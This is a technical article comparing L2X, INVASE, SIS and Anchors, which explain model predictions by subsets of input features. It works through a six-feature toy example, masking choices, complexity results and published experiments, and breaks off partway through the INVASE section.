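# Explaining predictions with feature subsets: subset size and overlap in L2X, INVASE, SIS and Anchors

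## Explaining a prediction by a subset of its features

A trained machine-learning model takes an input and produces an output, such as labelling a film review "positive" or "negative", or a loan application "approve" or "refuse". Nobody can tell from a large neural network's parameters why it produced a particular output, so researchers have built methods that reconstruct the reasons for individual predictions afterwards. Some of these methods return a subset of the input's features, such as certain words in a review or columns in a table. This subset is meant to be enough to produce the output, more or less regardless of the rest of the input.

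*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) describes a journal that screens submissions with a classifier. The editor tells an author that a submission failed because it has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points. These two features are enough for rejection, whatever else the submission contains. The submission is the instance (the input whose prediction needs explaining), and a feature is any indexable part of an input, such as a word, a patch of pixels or a table column.

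L2X, INVASE, SIS and Anchors are four methods from 2018 and 2019 that explain a prediction by a subset of its features. They differ in how the subset's size is determined and in whether a prediction gets one subset or several.

### A six-feature example

Those differences can be seen in a model small enough to check by hand. It has six features, each independently on or off with equal probability. The model outputs yes if features 1 and 2 are both on, if 2 and 3 are both on, or if 4, 5 and 6 are all on, and no otherwise. It outputs yes for 29 of the 64 possible inputs. When a method removes a feature, that feature is set to off.

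Instance A has all six switches on, and the model predicts yes. Three groups of switches, {1,2}, {2,3} and {4,5,6}, are each enough for that prediction, and none would be enough with a switch removed. Instance B has only switches 4, 5 and 6 on, and {4,5,6} is the only such group for its yes prediction. A's groups differ in size and two of them share switch 2, so a method that requires groups to be the same size, or to have no switches in common, cannot report all three.

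In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021) use a function that checks whether an eight-digit binary string contains three zeros in a row. On the string 01000010 it outputs yes. Positions 3 to 5 and positions 4 to 6 each justify this output, and the two subsets share two digits. For decision trees, which query one feature after another and follow the branches to an output, *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that a single instance can have exponentially many such subsets, each with no unnecessary features. The paper adds that in many practical cases the number of subsets is very large, and some are very different from one another.

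### Importance scores and dataset-wide feature selection

The more familiar kind of explanation assigns a number to every feature. LIME, a 2016 method, generates altered versions of the instance, fits a sparse linear model to the resulting outputs, and reports the weights. Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, divide credit for the output among the features. One can compute them exactly for instance A by starting with every switch off, turning the switches on one at a time in each of the 720 possible orders, and crediting the switch that changes the output from no to yes. Feature 2 gets 0.43 of the credit, features 1 and 3 get 0.13 each, and features 4, 5 and 6 get 0.10 each.

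This ranking is sensible, but it does not show which features were enough for the prediction. Features 4, 5 and 6 suffice together although their values add up to only 0.30, less than the 0.43 of feature 2, which does not suffice alone. Wäldchen and colleagues describe the difference in terms of coalitions. Shapley values divide a coalition's worth among its members, whereas the aim of a subset explanation is to find a small coalition with a guaranteed worth.

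In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), who also developed LIME, raise a different complaint about linear weights, that a reader cannot tell which other inputs they apply to. In one of their examples, LIME explains a sentiment model's output on a sentence containing "not bad" and gives "not" a positive weight. A reader who applied that weight to a sentence containing "not good" would predict the model's output wrongly. The rule "if *not* and *bad* are both present, the output is positive" includes the conditions for using it, so the reader knows that it does not apply to a sentence missing either word.

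Subset explanations also differ from ordinary statistical feature selection, which picks one set of features for a whole dataset. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) call their task *instancewise* feature selection in *Learning to Explain*, which introduced L2X, to mark the difference. In the six-feature example, every switch decides the output on some inputs, so a dataset-wide set that always fixed the output would have to contain all six. That set would be nearly useless as an explanation of B, because three switches were enough to fix B's output.

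### Masking

Testing whether a subset is enough requires removing the other features, but most models do not accept inputs with missing values. Masking works around this by replacing each removed feature's value with a stand-in, so that the model cannot use the original. The usual stand-ins are zero, the feature's average over the data, and a random draw.

L2X replaces unselected features with zeros. For text, Chen and colleagues set an unselected word's vector to zero. SIS uses averages instead. Anchors draws replacements at random, in a way that depends on the type of data. For text, it replaces a dropped word with another of the same part of speech, and similar words are more likely to be drawn. For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the conditions of the rule and sample the rest of the row as a whole from a validation set. For images, they lay a second picture over the regions that the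 rule leaves out.

The values that stand in for the omitted features can change the answer. With some of instance A's features kept "on", the table compares two ways of setting the rest: switching them all off and flipping a fair coin for each.

| Features of A kept on | Output with the rest off | Share of yes with the rest random |
|---|---|---|
| none | no | 0.45 |
| {1} | no | 0.56 |
| {2} | no | 0.78 |
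| {4,5} | no | 0.69 |
| {1,2} | yes | 1.00 |
| {2,3} | yes | 1.00 |
| {4,5,6} | yes | 1.00 |

Suppose a subset is enough when A outputs yes in at least three cases out of four. Then feature 2 alone is enough under random draws, because at least one of its partners, 1 or 3, is usually on, but it is not enough under the off mask. At a threshold of 0.95, the level Ribeiro and colleagues use, the two treatments agree about A again, and a subset passes only if it contains one of the three full groups. If masked features were set to on instead, A would still output yes with all six masked, so the empty set would count as an explanation.

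A fixed stand-in also hides any feature that already has the stand-in's value. When every switch is off, the model outputs "no" and masking changes nothing, so no feature seems to matter. But guaranteeing that output requires knowing the state of at least two switches, for example that 2 and 4 are off. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019) accept this consequence in *What made you do this?*, the SIS paper. Their method returns no subset when the fully masked input already gets the decision, because they consider such a decision a kind of default and find it hard to see which part of the instance would be responsible for it.

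For a linear model, replacing features with their averages changes the prediction by the same amount in expectation as replacing them with random draws. Carter and colleagues found that the two also had roughly the same effect on the neural networks they tried. Zeros changed the predictions more, which suggests that a zero carried information instead of standing for "unknown". The researchers chose averages, partly because random draws require more model evaluations and give a different result on each run. In the six-feature example, however, an average would be half on, a value for which the model has no rule.

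Random draws can produce inputs that would never occur in practice. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this for images, where their subset for the label "beagle" covers parts of a dog and the rest of the picture can be anything. The network still gave "beagle" a probability of more than 90 per cent on pictures in which the animal had a human body or was underwater. These results are informative about the network, but less so about its behaviour on ordinary photographs. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) compare 26 explanation methods by how they remove features. They argue for drawing the missing values from their distribution given the remaining features, and show that only this choice agrees with the standard axioms of probability. For independent switches, this is the same as flipping a coin for each missing value, but the words of a sentence are not independent,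 so their conditional distribution has to be estimated.

### Sufficient, minimal and smallest subsets

Let $x$ be the instance, $f$ the model, $S$ a subset of the features and $x_S$ the instance's values on that subset. A subset is *sufficient* if its values keep the prediction, by a stated test, when the other features vary or take mask values. The phrase "by a stated test" matters, since several tests are in use. The strictest demands the same output for every possible filling of the other features:

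$$f(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(x) \quad \text{for all } z.$$

A probabilistic test asks only that the output stay the same often enough when the other features are random, with $\delta$ as the required share:

$$\Pr_z\left[f(z) = f(x) \mid z_S = x_S\right] \ge \delta.$$

Anchors applies a test of this second form. SIS fills in the remaining features with one fixed mask and requires the model's score to stay at or above a threshold $\tau$. The strict test has the clearest meaning but has worked worst in practice. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that an attacker can often flip an image classifier's output by changing one small region, so a subset that preserves the output however the other features are filled in has to cover much of the picture, even when the object is small.

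A sufficient subset is *minimal* if none of its proper subsets is sufficient. It is *smallest* if no other sufficient subset has fewer features. Every smallest subset is minimal, but the reverse fails: for instance A, {4,5,6} is minimal, and the smallest subsets are {1,2} and {2,3}. For B, {4,5,6} is both. (Other authors use "minimum" or "cardinally minimal" for smallest, and "subset-minimal" for minimal.)

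An obvious way to look for a minimal subset is to start with all the features, drop any one whose removal leaves the rest sufficient, and stop when none can be dropped. This works under the strict test because fixing an extra feature only shortens the list of fillings to check. If some smaller set inside $S$ passes, so does every set between the two, including $S$ with some single feature removed. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, show that this argument fails when $\delta$ is below 1.

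Their counterexample has three on/off features, all on in the instance, and $\delta = 5/8$. The probabilities they give fit only one function, which outputs yes on every input except those with exactly two features on. With all three features fixed, the output is always yes. If any one is random while the other two stay fixed, the output is yes only half the time, which is below $\delta$, so the procedure stops at three features. But with no features fixed, the output is yes on five of the eight inputs, so the empty set meets the threshold. A fixed "off" mask fails in the same way on this function, since masking one feature changes the output to no and masking a second changes it back to yes.

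The problem arises because the function is not monotone. A model is monotone if turning a switch on never changes a yes into a no, and for such models dropping one feature at a time is safe. The six-feature example is monotone, but even there, fixing another feature of instance B can make its prediction less certain. When features 4 and 5 are fixed at "on" and the others vary, the output is yes in 69 per cent of cases. Also fixing feature 2 at "off", as it is in B, lowers the share to 50 per cent. When a monotone model's prediction is yes, only the features that are off can have this effect. The procedure can always drop those, and fixing more of the features that are on never lowers the share of yes outputs, so if no single feature can be dropped, no group can be dropped either.

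Neural networks are not guaranteed to be monotonic. For SIS, Carter and colleagues prove only the weaker guarantee in general, that removing any single feature from a returned subset makes the score fall below the threshold. The subset might still contain a much smaller sufficient subset.

### Trained selectors and searches for each instance

L2X, short for "learning to explain", trains one network to pick features and a second to predict the model's output from those features alone. The user sets the number of features in advance, and it is the same for every instance.

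INVASE (instance-wise variable selection) also trains one network to select features and another to predict from them. It penalizes the number of selected features instead of fixing it, so the subset size can vary between instances.

SIS (sufficient input subsets) masks an instance's features one at a time to find a small subset that keeps the model's score above a threshold. It then repeats the search on the features outside that subset, which yields a list of subsets that share no features.

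Anchors builds an if-then rule from features of the instance and stops when a large enough share of altered inputs that satisfy the rule receive the same prediction as the instance. The user sets the required share, which determines the length of the rule.

L2X and INVASE train a selector, a network that learns from many inputs to output a feature subset for each one. SIS and Anchors train nothing and run a new search for each instance. The most visible consequence is a difference in how much computation each explanation takes. Once L2X has trained its selector, an explanation takes a single pass through it, whereas Chen and colleagues say that LIME and the usual approximation of Shapley values need thousands of evaluations of the original model per instance. To rank the words of a 200-word review for its first subset, SIS must try every remaining word at every step, which takes about 20,000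 evaluations, although many of them can run in parallel.

The other consequence is that the methods differ in which model a subset is "enough" for. SIS and Anchors run altered inputs through the original model. If SIS returns a subset, the model's own score on the masked instance has passed the threshold. In L2X, the selector learns to pick features from which a second network, the predictor, predicts the output well on average over the training inputs. Covert and colleagues accordingly class L2X as removing features by means of a surrogate, and INVASE as relying on a model trained with missing features. A subset from L2X or INVASE is thus evidence that its features carry information about the output, but finding out whether the original model would give the same output on those features alone requires running that model on them.

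The trained approach still has advantages. A predictor trained on masked inputs is suited to them, while the original model may react to a sentence full of zeros in ways that have nothing to do with the instance. A selector also learns from the whole distribution of inputs, which Chen and colleagues consider an advantage over methods that look at one instance in isolation. However, a mistake in training can affect the explanation of any instance, and a single pass through the selector would not reveal it.

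### How hard it is to find a smallest subset

Six features have only 64 subsets, so one can try them all, but a 200-word review has about $10^{60}$. Theoretical results mostly rule out a procedure that avoids this enumeration.

For yes/no models with on/off features, Barceló and colleagues asked how hard it is to decide whether an instance has a subset of at most $k$ features that is sufficient under the strict test. This is easy for a perceptron, a model that compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. An algorithm can rank the features by how strongly each one's value in the instance pushes towards the model's output, then check whether the top $k$ suffice. For decision trees the problem is NP-complete, so no algorithm can solve it in time polynomial in the size of the input unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect. This is a little surprising, since decision trees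 have a reputation for being easy to interpret.

The problem is harder still for neural networks with rectified-linear units. The chosen subset must keep the output the same under *every* filling of the other features, so testing each candidate subset requires its own search over fillings. The problem is complete for $\Sigma_2^p$, a class that complexity theorists believe lies strictly above NP. Even checking one proposed subset is coNP-complete for these networks, whereas the check is fast for trees and perceptrons.

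The strict test may be too demanding to be the relevant one, but tolerating a few exceptions does not make the problem easier. Wäldchen and colleagues studied the probabilistic test for Boolean circuits, which neural networks can imitate, with the other features set uniformly at random. They showed that for any $\delta$ strictly between 0 and 1, deciding whether a sufficient subset of at most $k$ features exists is complete for the class NP$^{\text{PP}}$. The "NP" reflects the search among subsets, and the "PP" reflects the work of checking each candidate exactly, which requires counting the ways to fill in the other features that leave the output unchanged.

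Sampling can replace exact counting. If either judgment is acceptable for subsets whose true share lies within a margin $\gamma$ below $\delta$, then $2\ln 3/\gamma^2$ random fillings are enough to judge a candidate correctly with probability at least two thirds, according to a lemma in the earlier version of the work, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*. For a margin of 0.1 that is 220 fillings, however many features the input has. Finding the smallest subset is still hard, even approximately. Returning all $d$ features overshoots the smallest size by a factor of at most $d$, and Wäldchen and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a much better factor, meaning $d^{1-\alpha}$ for any $\alpha$ above zero, unless P = NP.

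They also connect the result to Anchors. If the random values are uniform, the rule that applies to the largest share of inputs is the one with the fewest features, so finding the best anchor is the same problem. For the more local perturbations that Anchors uses in practice, they only conjecture that the hardness result also holds.

Finding a minimal subset, instead of a smallest one, can still be hard. Under the strict test, dropping features one at a time quickly finds a minimal subset for a decision tree. But Arenas and colleagues prove that under the probabilistic test, when $\delta$ is part of the problem, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a minimal subset even for decision trees, unless P = NP. They also show that the one-at-a-time procedure still works for monotone trees.

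Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, extend these hardness results to neural networks and tree ensembles, with the random values drawn from a finite dataset. No polynomial-time algorithm can find a minimal subset for a single instance, and the size of a smallest subset cannot be approximated within any bounded factor, even with a dataset of one point. If the dropped features take their values from that one point, they are replaced by fixed values, much as in SIS. The paper also shows that it is far easier to find one subset for the whole dataset. Averaged over all inputs, the share of unchanged outputs never falls when a feature is added, so a greedy procedure finds a minimal subset. If the features are independent, the size of the subset it finds is also within a constant factor of the smallest possible.

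All of these are worst-case results, as Wäldchen and colleagues stress in the 2019 version. They rule out a fast method that works for every model, but people routinely solve NP-hard problems when the inputs are easy. Arenas and colleagues, for example, used SAT solvers, general-purpose programs for logical constraints, to find probabilistic explanations for practical decision trees.

Each of the four methods therefore approximates the search for a subset. An exact version of L2X would have to sum over every subset of the chosen size, about $2 \times 10^{16}$ of them for ten words out of 200, so L2X instead trains its selector by gradient steps on a smooth approximation of the choice. INVASE also uses a trained network to choose the subset. At each step, SIS masks the feature whose removal lowers the model's output least, and it does not revisit that choice. Anchors starts with an empty rule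 and adds conditions, keeping the candidates with the highest estimated precision. None of the four methods is proven to find a smallest subset for an arbitrary model.

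## L2X and a subset size fixed in advance

L2X explains any classifier whose output probabilities one can query. The selector is trained for a subset size $k$ that the user sets, so changing $k$ means training a new selector.

### The objective

Let $X$ be a random input and $Y$ the output that the model gives for it. An explainer $\mathcal{E}$ maps each input to a subset $S$ of $k$ features, or to a probability distribution over such subsets. Chen and colleagues look for the explainer whose selected values $X_S$ have the most mutual information with the output:

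$$\max_{\mathcal{E}} I(X_S; Y) \quad \text{subject to } S \sim \mathcal{E}(X),\ |S| = k.$$

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. It is an average over all inputs, whereas an explanation concerns a single instance. Theorem 1 of the L2X paper connects the two. The best explainer picks, for each instance $x$,

$$S^*(x) = \arg\min_{|S| = k}\ \mathbb{E}_m\left[\log \frac{1}{P_m(Y \mid x_S)} \,\Big|\, x\right].$$

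Here $P_m(Y \mid x_S)$ is the distribution of the model's output given only the selected values, and $\mathbb{E}_m$ averages over the model's output on the full instance. The logarithm is the length of an efficient code for that output, so the best features are those that let someone who sees only their values encode the output in the fewest bits on average. If the model gives a definite answer, as in the six-feature example, this means choosing the $k$ features whose values make that answer most probable.

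No subset gives a higher expected log-probability for $x$ than $S^*(x)$, so no explainer can have a higher average over all inputs than one that always picks $S^*(x)$. An explainer that picks a worse subset on a set of inputs with positive probability has a lower average. When several subsets are equally good for $x$, $S^*(x)$ stands for all of them. Chen and colleagues allow the explainer to divide its probability among them in any way, and every division gives the same mutual information. An explainer that always returns the same one of these subsets is therefore optimal, but its user gets no sign that the others would have done equally well.

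The selector needs a size limit because the whole input carries at least as much information about the output as any part of it. Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability as statistical inference*, describe a general statistical model that includes L2X and INVASE as special cases, and they point out that an unconstrained selector could keep every feature. One remedy is to penalize the number of selected features. L2X instead uses a sampling procedure designed to produce subsets of a given size $k$. Chen and colleagues think the choice of $k$ is best left to the user, but say one can also tune it like any other training setting.

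### Training the two networks

Two obstacles stand between this objective and a working method. The first is that nobody knows $P_m(Y \mid x_S)$ for a complicated model. L2X replaces it with the predictor's output $Q_S$ and relies on the inequality

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log P_m(Y \mid X_S)\right] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\left[\log Q_S(Y \mid X_S)\right].$$

The two sides are equal only when the predictor's probabilities are exactly right. Training increases the right-hand side, which improves the predictor and the selection together.

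In principle each subset needs its own distribution $Q_S$. L2X uses one network for all subsets and sets the unselected features to zero, so the network has to identify them by their zeros. This works for continuous inputs, which Chen and colleagues assume at this step, because a continuous feature is almost never exactly zero. In the six-feature example, zero already means "off", so the network could not distinguish an unselected feature from one that is off. The calculations below therefore assume an ideal predictor that gives the right probabilities for every subset.

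Covert and colleagues show that L2X can be interpreted in terms of mutual information only when the predictor matches the true conditional distribution, and real predictors don't fully match it. L2X then selects the features from which one particular network predicts best. That network may also learn to infer the answer from which features the selector picks (encoding).

The second obstacle is the number of possible subsets, so L2X samples them in a way that still lets gradients reach the selector. The selector gives each feature a score, and the scores define probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_d$. To draw one feature with these probabilities, one can add random noise $G_i$ from a Gumbel distribution to each $\log p_i$ and take the largest result. Taking the largest has no useful gradient, so L2X uses a smooth version, the Gumbel-softmax:

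$$C_i = \frac{\exp\left((\log p_i + G_i)/t\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{d} \exp\left((\log p_j + G_j)/t\right)}.$$

At a low temperature $t$ (Chen and colleagues use 0.1), each draw puts nearly all the weight on a single feature. L2X makes $k$ independent draws and keeps each feature's highest weight across them. It multiplies the instance by these weights and passes the result to the predictor. It then compares the prediction with the original model's output probabilities and adjusts both networks. This requires only inputs and the original model's outputs on them, not labelled data.

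Because the draws are independent, the same feature can be drawn more than once. The scheme that L2X approximates discards repeats, so it selects *at most* $k$ distinct features during training. After training, L2X ranks the features by score and takes the top $k$ instead of drawing at random. The selector therefore often trains on smaller subsets than it later returns.

Suppose $k = 2$, with discrete draws and an ideal predictor. For instance A, which has all six switches on, the selector does best by giving feature 2 a probability of 0.70 and splitting the remaining 0.30 between features 1 and 3. It draws one of the sufficient pairs, {1,2} or {2,3}, only 42 per cent of the time. In 49 per cent of cases it draws feature 2 twice, and the predictor receives only one switch. The final ranking still gives a correct answer, since its top two features are 2 and whichever of 1 and 3 has the higher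 score. But every way of splitting the 0.30 gives the same loss, so which of the two scores higher depends on chance during training.

### One size for different instances

If the predictor is ideal and selection is exact, L2X's answers follow directly from Theorem 1. The table shows the best subsets for instance A and for instance B, which has only switches 4, 5 and 6 on. For each subset, it also gives the probability of a yes when the other switches are random.

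| $k$ | Best choice for A | Probability of yes | Best choice for B | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {2} | 25/32 | {4}, {5} or {6} | 17/32 |
| 2 | {1,2} or {2,3} | 1 | {4,5}, {4,6} or {5,6} | 11/16 |
| 3 | any of 8 triples | 1 | {4,5,6} | 1 |

For A the right size is 2. At $k = 3$, 8 of the 20 possible triples guarantee a yes, and nothing in L2X favors one of the eight over another. Seven of them contain {1,2} or {2,3} plus a feature that could be dropped. The eighth, {4,5,6}, has no surplus feature but shares no features with the other two reasons. A user who receives {1,2,5} cannot tell from it that 5 is unnecessary.

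For B, the right subset size is 3. At $k = 2$, L2X returns a pair such as {4,5}, in the same form as its answer for A and with no indication that the pair is incomplete.

Tuning $k$ does not remove the mismatch. Of the 64 possible inputs to this model, 52 have a sufficient pair of features, and the other 12 need three. With $k = 2$, L2X selects too few features for those 12. With $k = 3$, it can return a sufficient subset for every input, but for most inputs at least some of the subsets it may return contain a surplus feature.

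When $k$ is too small, the answer can also be misleading. If switch 2 is turned on in B as well, the output is still yes, but only because of 4, 5 and 6: switch 2 has no effect unless 1 or 3 is on, and both are off. Yet at $k = 1$ L2X picks {2}, because 25 of the 32 inputs with switch 2 on get a yes. At $k = 2$ it picks 2 together with one of 4, 5 and 6, which raises the probability of a yes to 13/16. It drops 2 and returns {4,5,6} only at $k = 3$. L2X selects the features whose values best predict the output, so when $k$ is too small for the selected features to determine the output, it can choose a feature that is usually predictive over one that contributed to this prediction.

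### The experiments

Chen and colleagues first tested L2X in 2018 on four synthetic datasets, where they knew which features mattered. Each dataset has about ten features drawn from normal distributions. In the first, the output depends on the product of two features, neither of which predicts it alone. In the second and third, the output depends on four features. In the fourth, the "switch" dataset, the first feature determines which of two groups of four other features the output depends on, so the relevant features differ between instances.

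They trained a neural network on each dataset, ran L2X and several other methods on it, and checked how highly each method ranked the true features. L2X tied for best with DeepLIFT and SHAP on the first dataset and did best on the third and on the switch dataset. On the second, all the methods were near the optimum. L2X was also the fastest. Even including its training time, it took much less time than LIME or SHAP to produce 10,000 explanations.

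These results are evidence that L2X can find relevant features that change from one instance to the next. They provide little evidence about subset size, because Chen and colleagues set $k$ to the known number of true features. That number is constant even in the switch dataset, where every instance has five true features (the first feature and one group of four). None of the four datasets resembles the six-feature example, in which some inputs need two features and others need three.

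The true features are unknown in real data, so Chen and colleagues masked everything outside the selected subset with zeros, gave the masked input to the original model, and counted how often its predicted label stayed the same. They call this rate post-hoc accuracy.

| Task | Features selected | Same label from the original model | Same label from human readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, convolutional network | 10 words | 0.908 | 0.844 |
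| Film reviews, hierarchical LSTM | 1 sentence | 0.849 | 0.774 |
| Handwritten 3 or 8 | 4 of 49 patches | 0.958 | not tested |

The reviews come from the IMDB dataset and average 231 words, so ten words are about 4 per cent of a typical review. The LSTM, a network that reads text in sequence, summarizes each sentence and then combines the summaries. For the single sentence, the paper's text gives 84.4 per cent agreement, but its table gives 0.849. The digits are images of 28 by 28 pixels, divided into patches of 4 by 4.

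For the human test, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk inferred the sentiment of 500 reviews from the selected words or sentence. The 84.4 per cent for ten words is slightly above the 83.3 per cent that Chen and colleagues cite for people who read the whole review. But Chen and colleagues left out reviews that the workers judged neutral, and in some of those the selected words conveyed no sentiment, so the comparison makes L2X look slightly better than it is.

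Agreement of 0.908 is high for ten words. But for about one review in eleven, the original model changed its label when it saw only those words, and L2X still returned ten words for these reviews. The figure also doesn't show how many of the remaining reviews needed only two or three words. Some of the agreement requires no informative words, because the model labels even a fully masked review as positive or negative, and any review that originally got the same label can keep it without them. Chen and colleagues don't report the agreement for randomly chosen words, which would have shown how much this matters.

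In the six-feature example, an ideal L2X with $k = 2$ would score 59 out of 64 on this test with the off mask, although only 52 inputs have a sufficient pair. The other seven inputs that pass have the output no, and they keep it under any masking because a fully masked input also gets a no.

### Drawing exactly k features

Later researchers mostly kept the fixed size and worked on the sampling. Xie and Ermon (2019), in *Reparameterizable Subset Sampling via Continuous Relaxations*, objected that L2X may draw the same feature repeatedly and so select fewer than $k$. Their procedure adds Gumbel noise to each feature's log-weight once and takes the $k$ largest results, which is equivalent to drawing features one at a time without replacement. To make this differentiable, they apply $k$ softmaxes in a row, each of which lowers the weight of features the earlier ones selected. On instance A with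 $k = 2$, a selector trained this way can put nearly all its weight on features 1 and 2 and draw that pair almost every time, instead of 42 per cent of the time.

The six-word review "read the book forget the movie" illustrates the problem. With $k = 10$, L2X could have selected the whole review, but it selected only part of it, and the sentiment model's confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.52. Repeated draws cannot be the direct cause, since both methods take the highest-scoring features at test time. A more likely cause is the blank padding that brings short reviews up to a standard length. If L2X scores some of the blanks above real words, it uses some of its ten selections on blanks.

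When Xie and Ermon repeated the IMDB experiments and changed only the sampling, average agreement rose slightly, from 90.7 to 91.7 per cent for ten words and from 82.9 to 83.2 per cent for one sentence. Their L2X figures are also close to the original ones, which is a useful replication.

Ahmed, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *SIMPLE*, found a much larger difference. Their method draws subsets of exactly $k$ features during training, with no smoothing. For the gradient, it uses each feature's exact probability of being in the subset, computed recursively in time proportional to $k$ times the number of features. They compared it with L2X on predicting beer reviewers' ratings from $k$ selected words of each review. Human annotators had marked the words that best accounted for the rating. The table shows the results for aroma ratings, with squared errors multiplied by 100.

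| Words selected | L2X: error | L2X: share also marked by annotators | SIMPLE: error | SIMPLE: share also marked by annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.75 | 34% | 2.27 | 57% |
| 10 | 6.68 | 27% | 2.23 | 47% |
| 15 | 7.71 | 23% | 3.20 | 53% |

L2X's error grew as it selected more words. An ideal predictor would do at least as well on average with fifteen well-chosen words as with five of them, so the cause is probably the training procedure, where a larger $k$ means more independent draws and more repeats. L2X's results also varied a lot between runs. On ratings of palate, 50 per cent of its words matched the annotators', against 45 per cent for SIMPLE, but L2X's figure had a spread of 14 points.

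*Revisiting Score Function Estimators for k-Subset Sampling* (Wijk, Vinuesa and Azizpour, 2024) also presents a method that draws exact subsets, and its gradient estimates are unbiased. The estimator does not require the network after the selector to be differentiable, so in principle one could train a selector directly against the original model, without the predictor. The paper's feature-selection results are only on a par with those of existing methods.

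L2X remains a standard point of comparison. *Unsupervised Dynamic Feature Selection for Robust Latent Spaces in Vision Tasks* (2025) lists it among four works that stand out in the field and credits it with remarkable results on supervised tasks. The paper also criticizes L2X because its memory use grows with the maximum number of selected features, which keeps $k$ small in practice, and because it requires one-dimensional inputs and rules out convolutional layers in the classifier. The second criticism may hold for some implementations, but in the digit experiment Chen and colleagues multiplied the selection with a two-dimensional image and used a convolutional predictor.

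Better sampling makes L2X return the $k$ features it should, but none of these methods addresses whether $k$ was the right number for the instance.

### Arguments for and against a fixed size

The best argument for a fixed size is that people have limited time and attention. If every explanation has ten words, a reader knows in advance how long each will take, and can compare two explanations without wondering whether one looks more convincing only because it is longer. A fixed size also makes comparisons between methods fairer, since in the human test a method that showed 30 words would have had an obvious advantage over one that showed ten.

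A fixed size is also easy to set. A user who knows nothing about how L2X works can understand a size of "ten words", but not the strength of a penalty. Senetaire and colleagues report that a penalty lets the number of features vary between instances, but that its best value is hard to find in practice.

Limited attention is a reason to cap the number of features, but L2X fixes the exact number. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) models an algorithm that shows a decision-maker at most $k$ features of each case. In simulations with data on about 1,500 homes in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area, choosing up to ten features separately for each home cut the decision-maker's loss by more than half compared with showing the same features for every home. But showing the maximum number was not always best, since an additional true fact can move a person's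 estimate in the wrong direction. Ten chosen features even led to better decisions than all 43 available. The result applies to L2X only by analogy, because the decision-makers were simulated and were estimating facts about a home, not trying to understand a model. It still suggests that a good explainer should be free to select fewer features than the maximum.

The main argument against a fixed size is that different predictions depend on different numbers of features, as instances A and B show. INVASE's developers raised the same objection. *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) adds that methods such as L2X are sensitive to the choice of $k$, so explanations of the same model can be inconsistent across settings. For example, in the version of B with switch 2 turned on, feature 2 is selected at $k = 1$ but not at $k = 3$,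 so a user who wants a shorter explanation cannot safely take the top of a longer one. The paper's alternative, AIM, learns a weight for every feature without fixing $k$ during training, so the same ranking can be cut at any length, though someone still has to choose the length.

*Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (2026) considers a fixed top-$k$ rule and an adaptive one, which keeps the highest-scoring features until they account for a fraction $\tau$ of the total importance. The adaptive rule lets the subset size vary between instances, but the size may not match the number of features each prediction needs. In the six-feature example, with Shapley values as the scores, feature 2 and either 1 or 3 together have 0.57 of the credit for A, so the rule stops at a sufficient pair only if $\tau$ is at most 0.57. For B, features 4, 5 and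 6 have a third of the credit each, so the rule keeps all three only if $\tau$ is above 0.67. No single $\tau$ gives both instances the right size, because the selected features' share of the credit does not determine whether they are sufficient.

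## INVASE and a subset size chosen for each instance

INVASE bases the size of a subset on how well the selected features predict the output on their own, rather than on a total of importance scores. Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar (2019) presented INVASE as a way to avoid the fixed subset size of earlier methods.

### The objective

Ideally, the selected features would leave the distribution of the output $Y$ exactly as it is when all the features are known, and the selection would be as small as this allows. Zhong and Zhang (2021), in *Uncertainty-aware INVASE*, restate the goal in this form. Exact equality may require many features, so in practice INVASE minimizes a cost that trades accuracy against size:

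$$\mathcal{L}(S) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(Y \mid X = x \,\big\|\, Y \mid X_{S(x)} = x_{S(x)}\big) + \lambda\,|S(x)|\Big].$$

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution of the output given the whole instance and its distribution given only the selected values. It is the average extra code length needed to encode the output when only those values are known, and it is zero when the two distributions agree. The second term adds $\lambda$ for every selected feature, with the same $\lambda$ for all instances in the dataset.

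L2X minimizes the same extra code length, but only among subsets of size $k$, so the two objectives rank subsets of the same size identically. INVASE's objective also compares subsets of different sizes.

In L2X, $Y$ is the output of an existing model, whereas in INVASE it is the true label in the dataset, on which INVASE trains its networks. Covert and colleagues therefore treat INVASE's own predictor as the model it explains. To explain an existing classifier, one would train INVASE on that classifier's outputs. In the six-feature example, this difference disappears if the labels are the model's own outputs.

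### Three networks and a policy gradient

The selector reads the whole instance and gives each feature its own probability $p_i(x)$. It then draws an independent on/off value $s_i$ for each, so the probability of a whole selection $s$ is

$$\pi(s \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{d} p_i(x)^{s_i}\,(1 - p_i(x))^{1 - s_i}.$$

This formula doesn't fix the number of selected features, so the selector can give two features a high probability on one input and three on another.

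The predictor receives the selected values, with a special symbol in place of each unselected one, and the selection $s$ itself. It can therefore distinguish a switch that is off from one that the selector left out, which L2X's zeros do not allow. The baseline network receives all the features and predicts the same label. Panda (2021), in *INVASE*, a summary of the original paper, gives the resulting estimate of the divergence. For a label $y$ it is

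$$\hat{l}(x, s) = \log f^{\text{base}}_y(x) - \log f^{\text{pred}}_y(x_s, s),$$

where each $f_y$ is the probability that the network assigns to $y$. If both networks give the right probabilities, the average of $\hat{l}$ over the labels is exactly the KL term.

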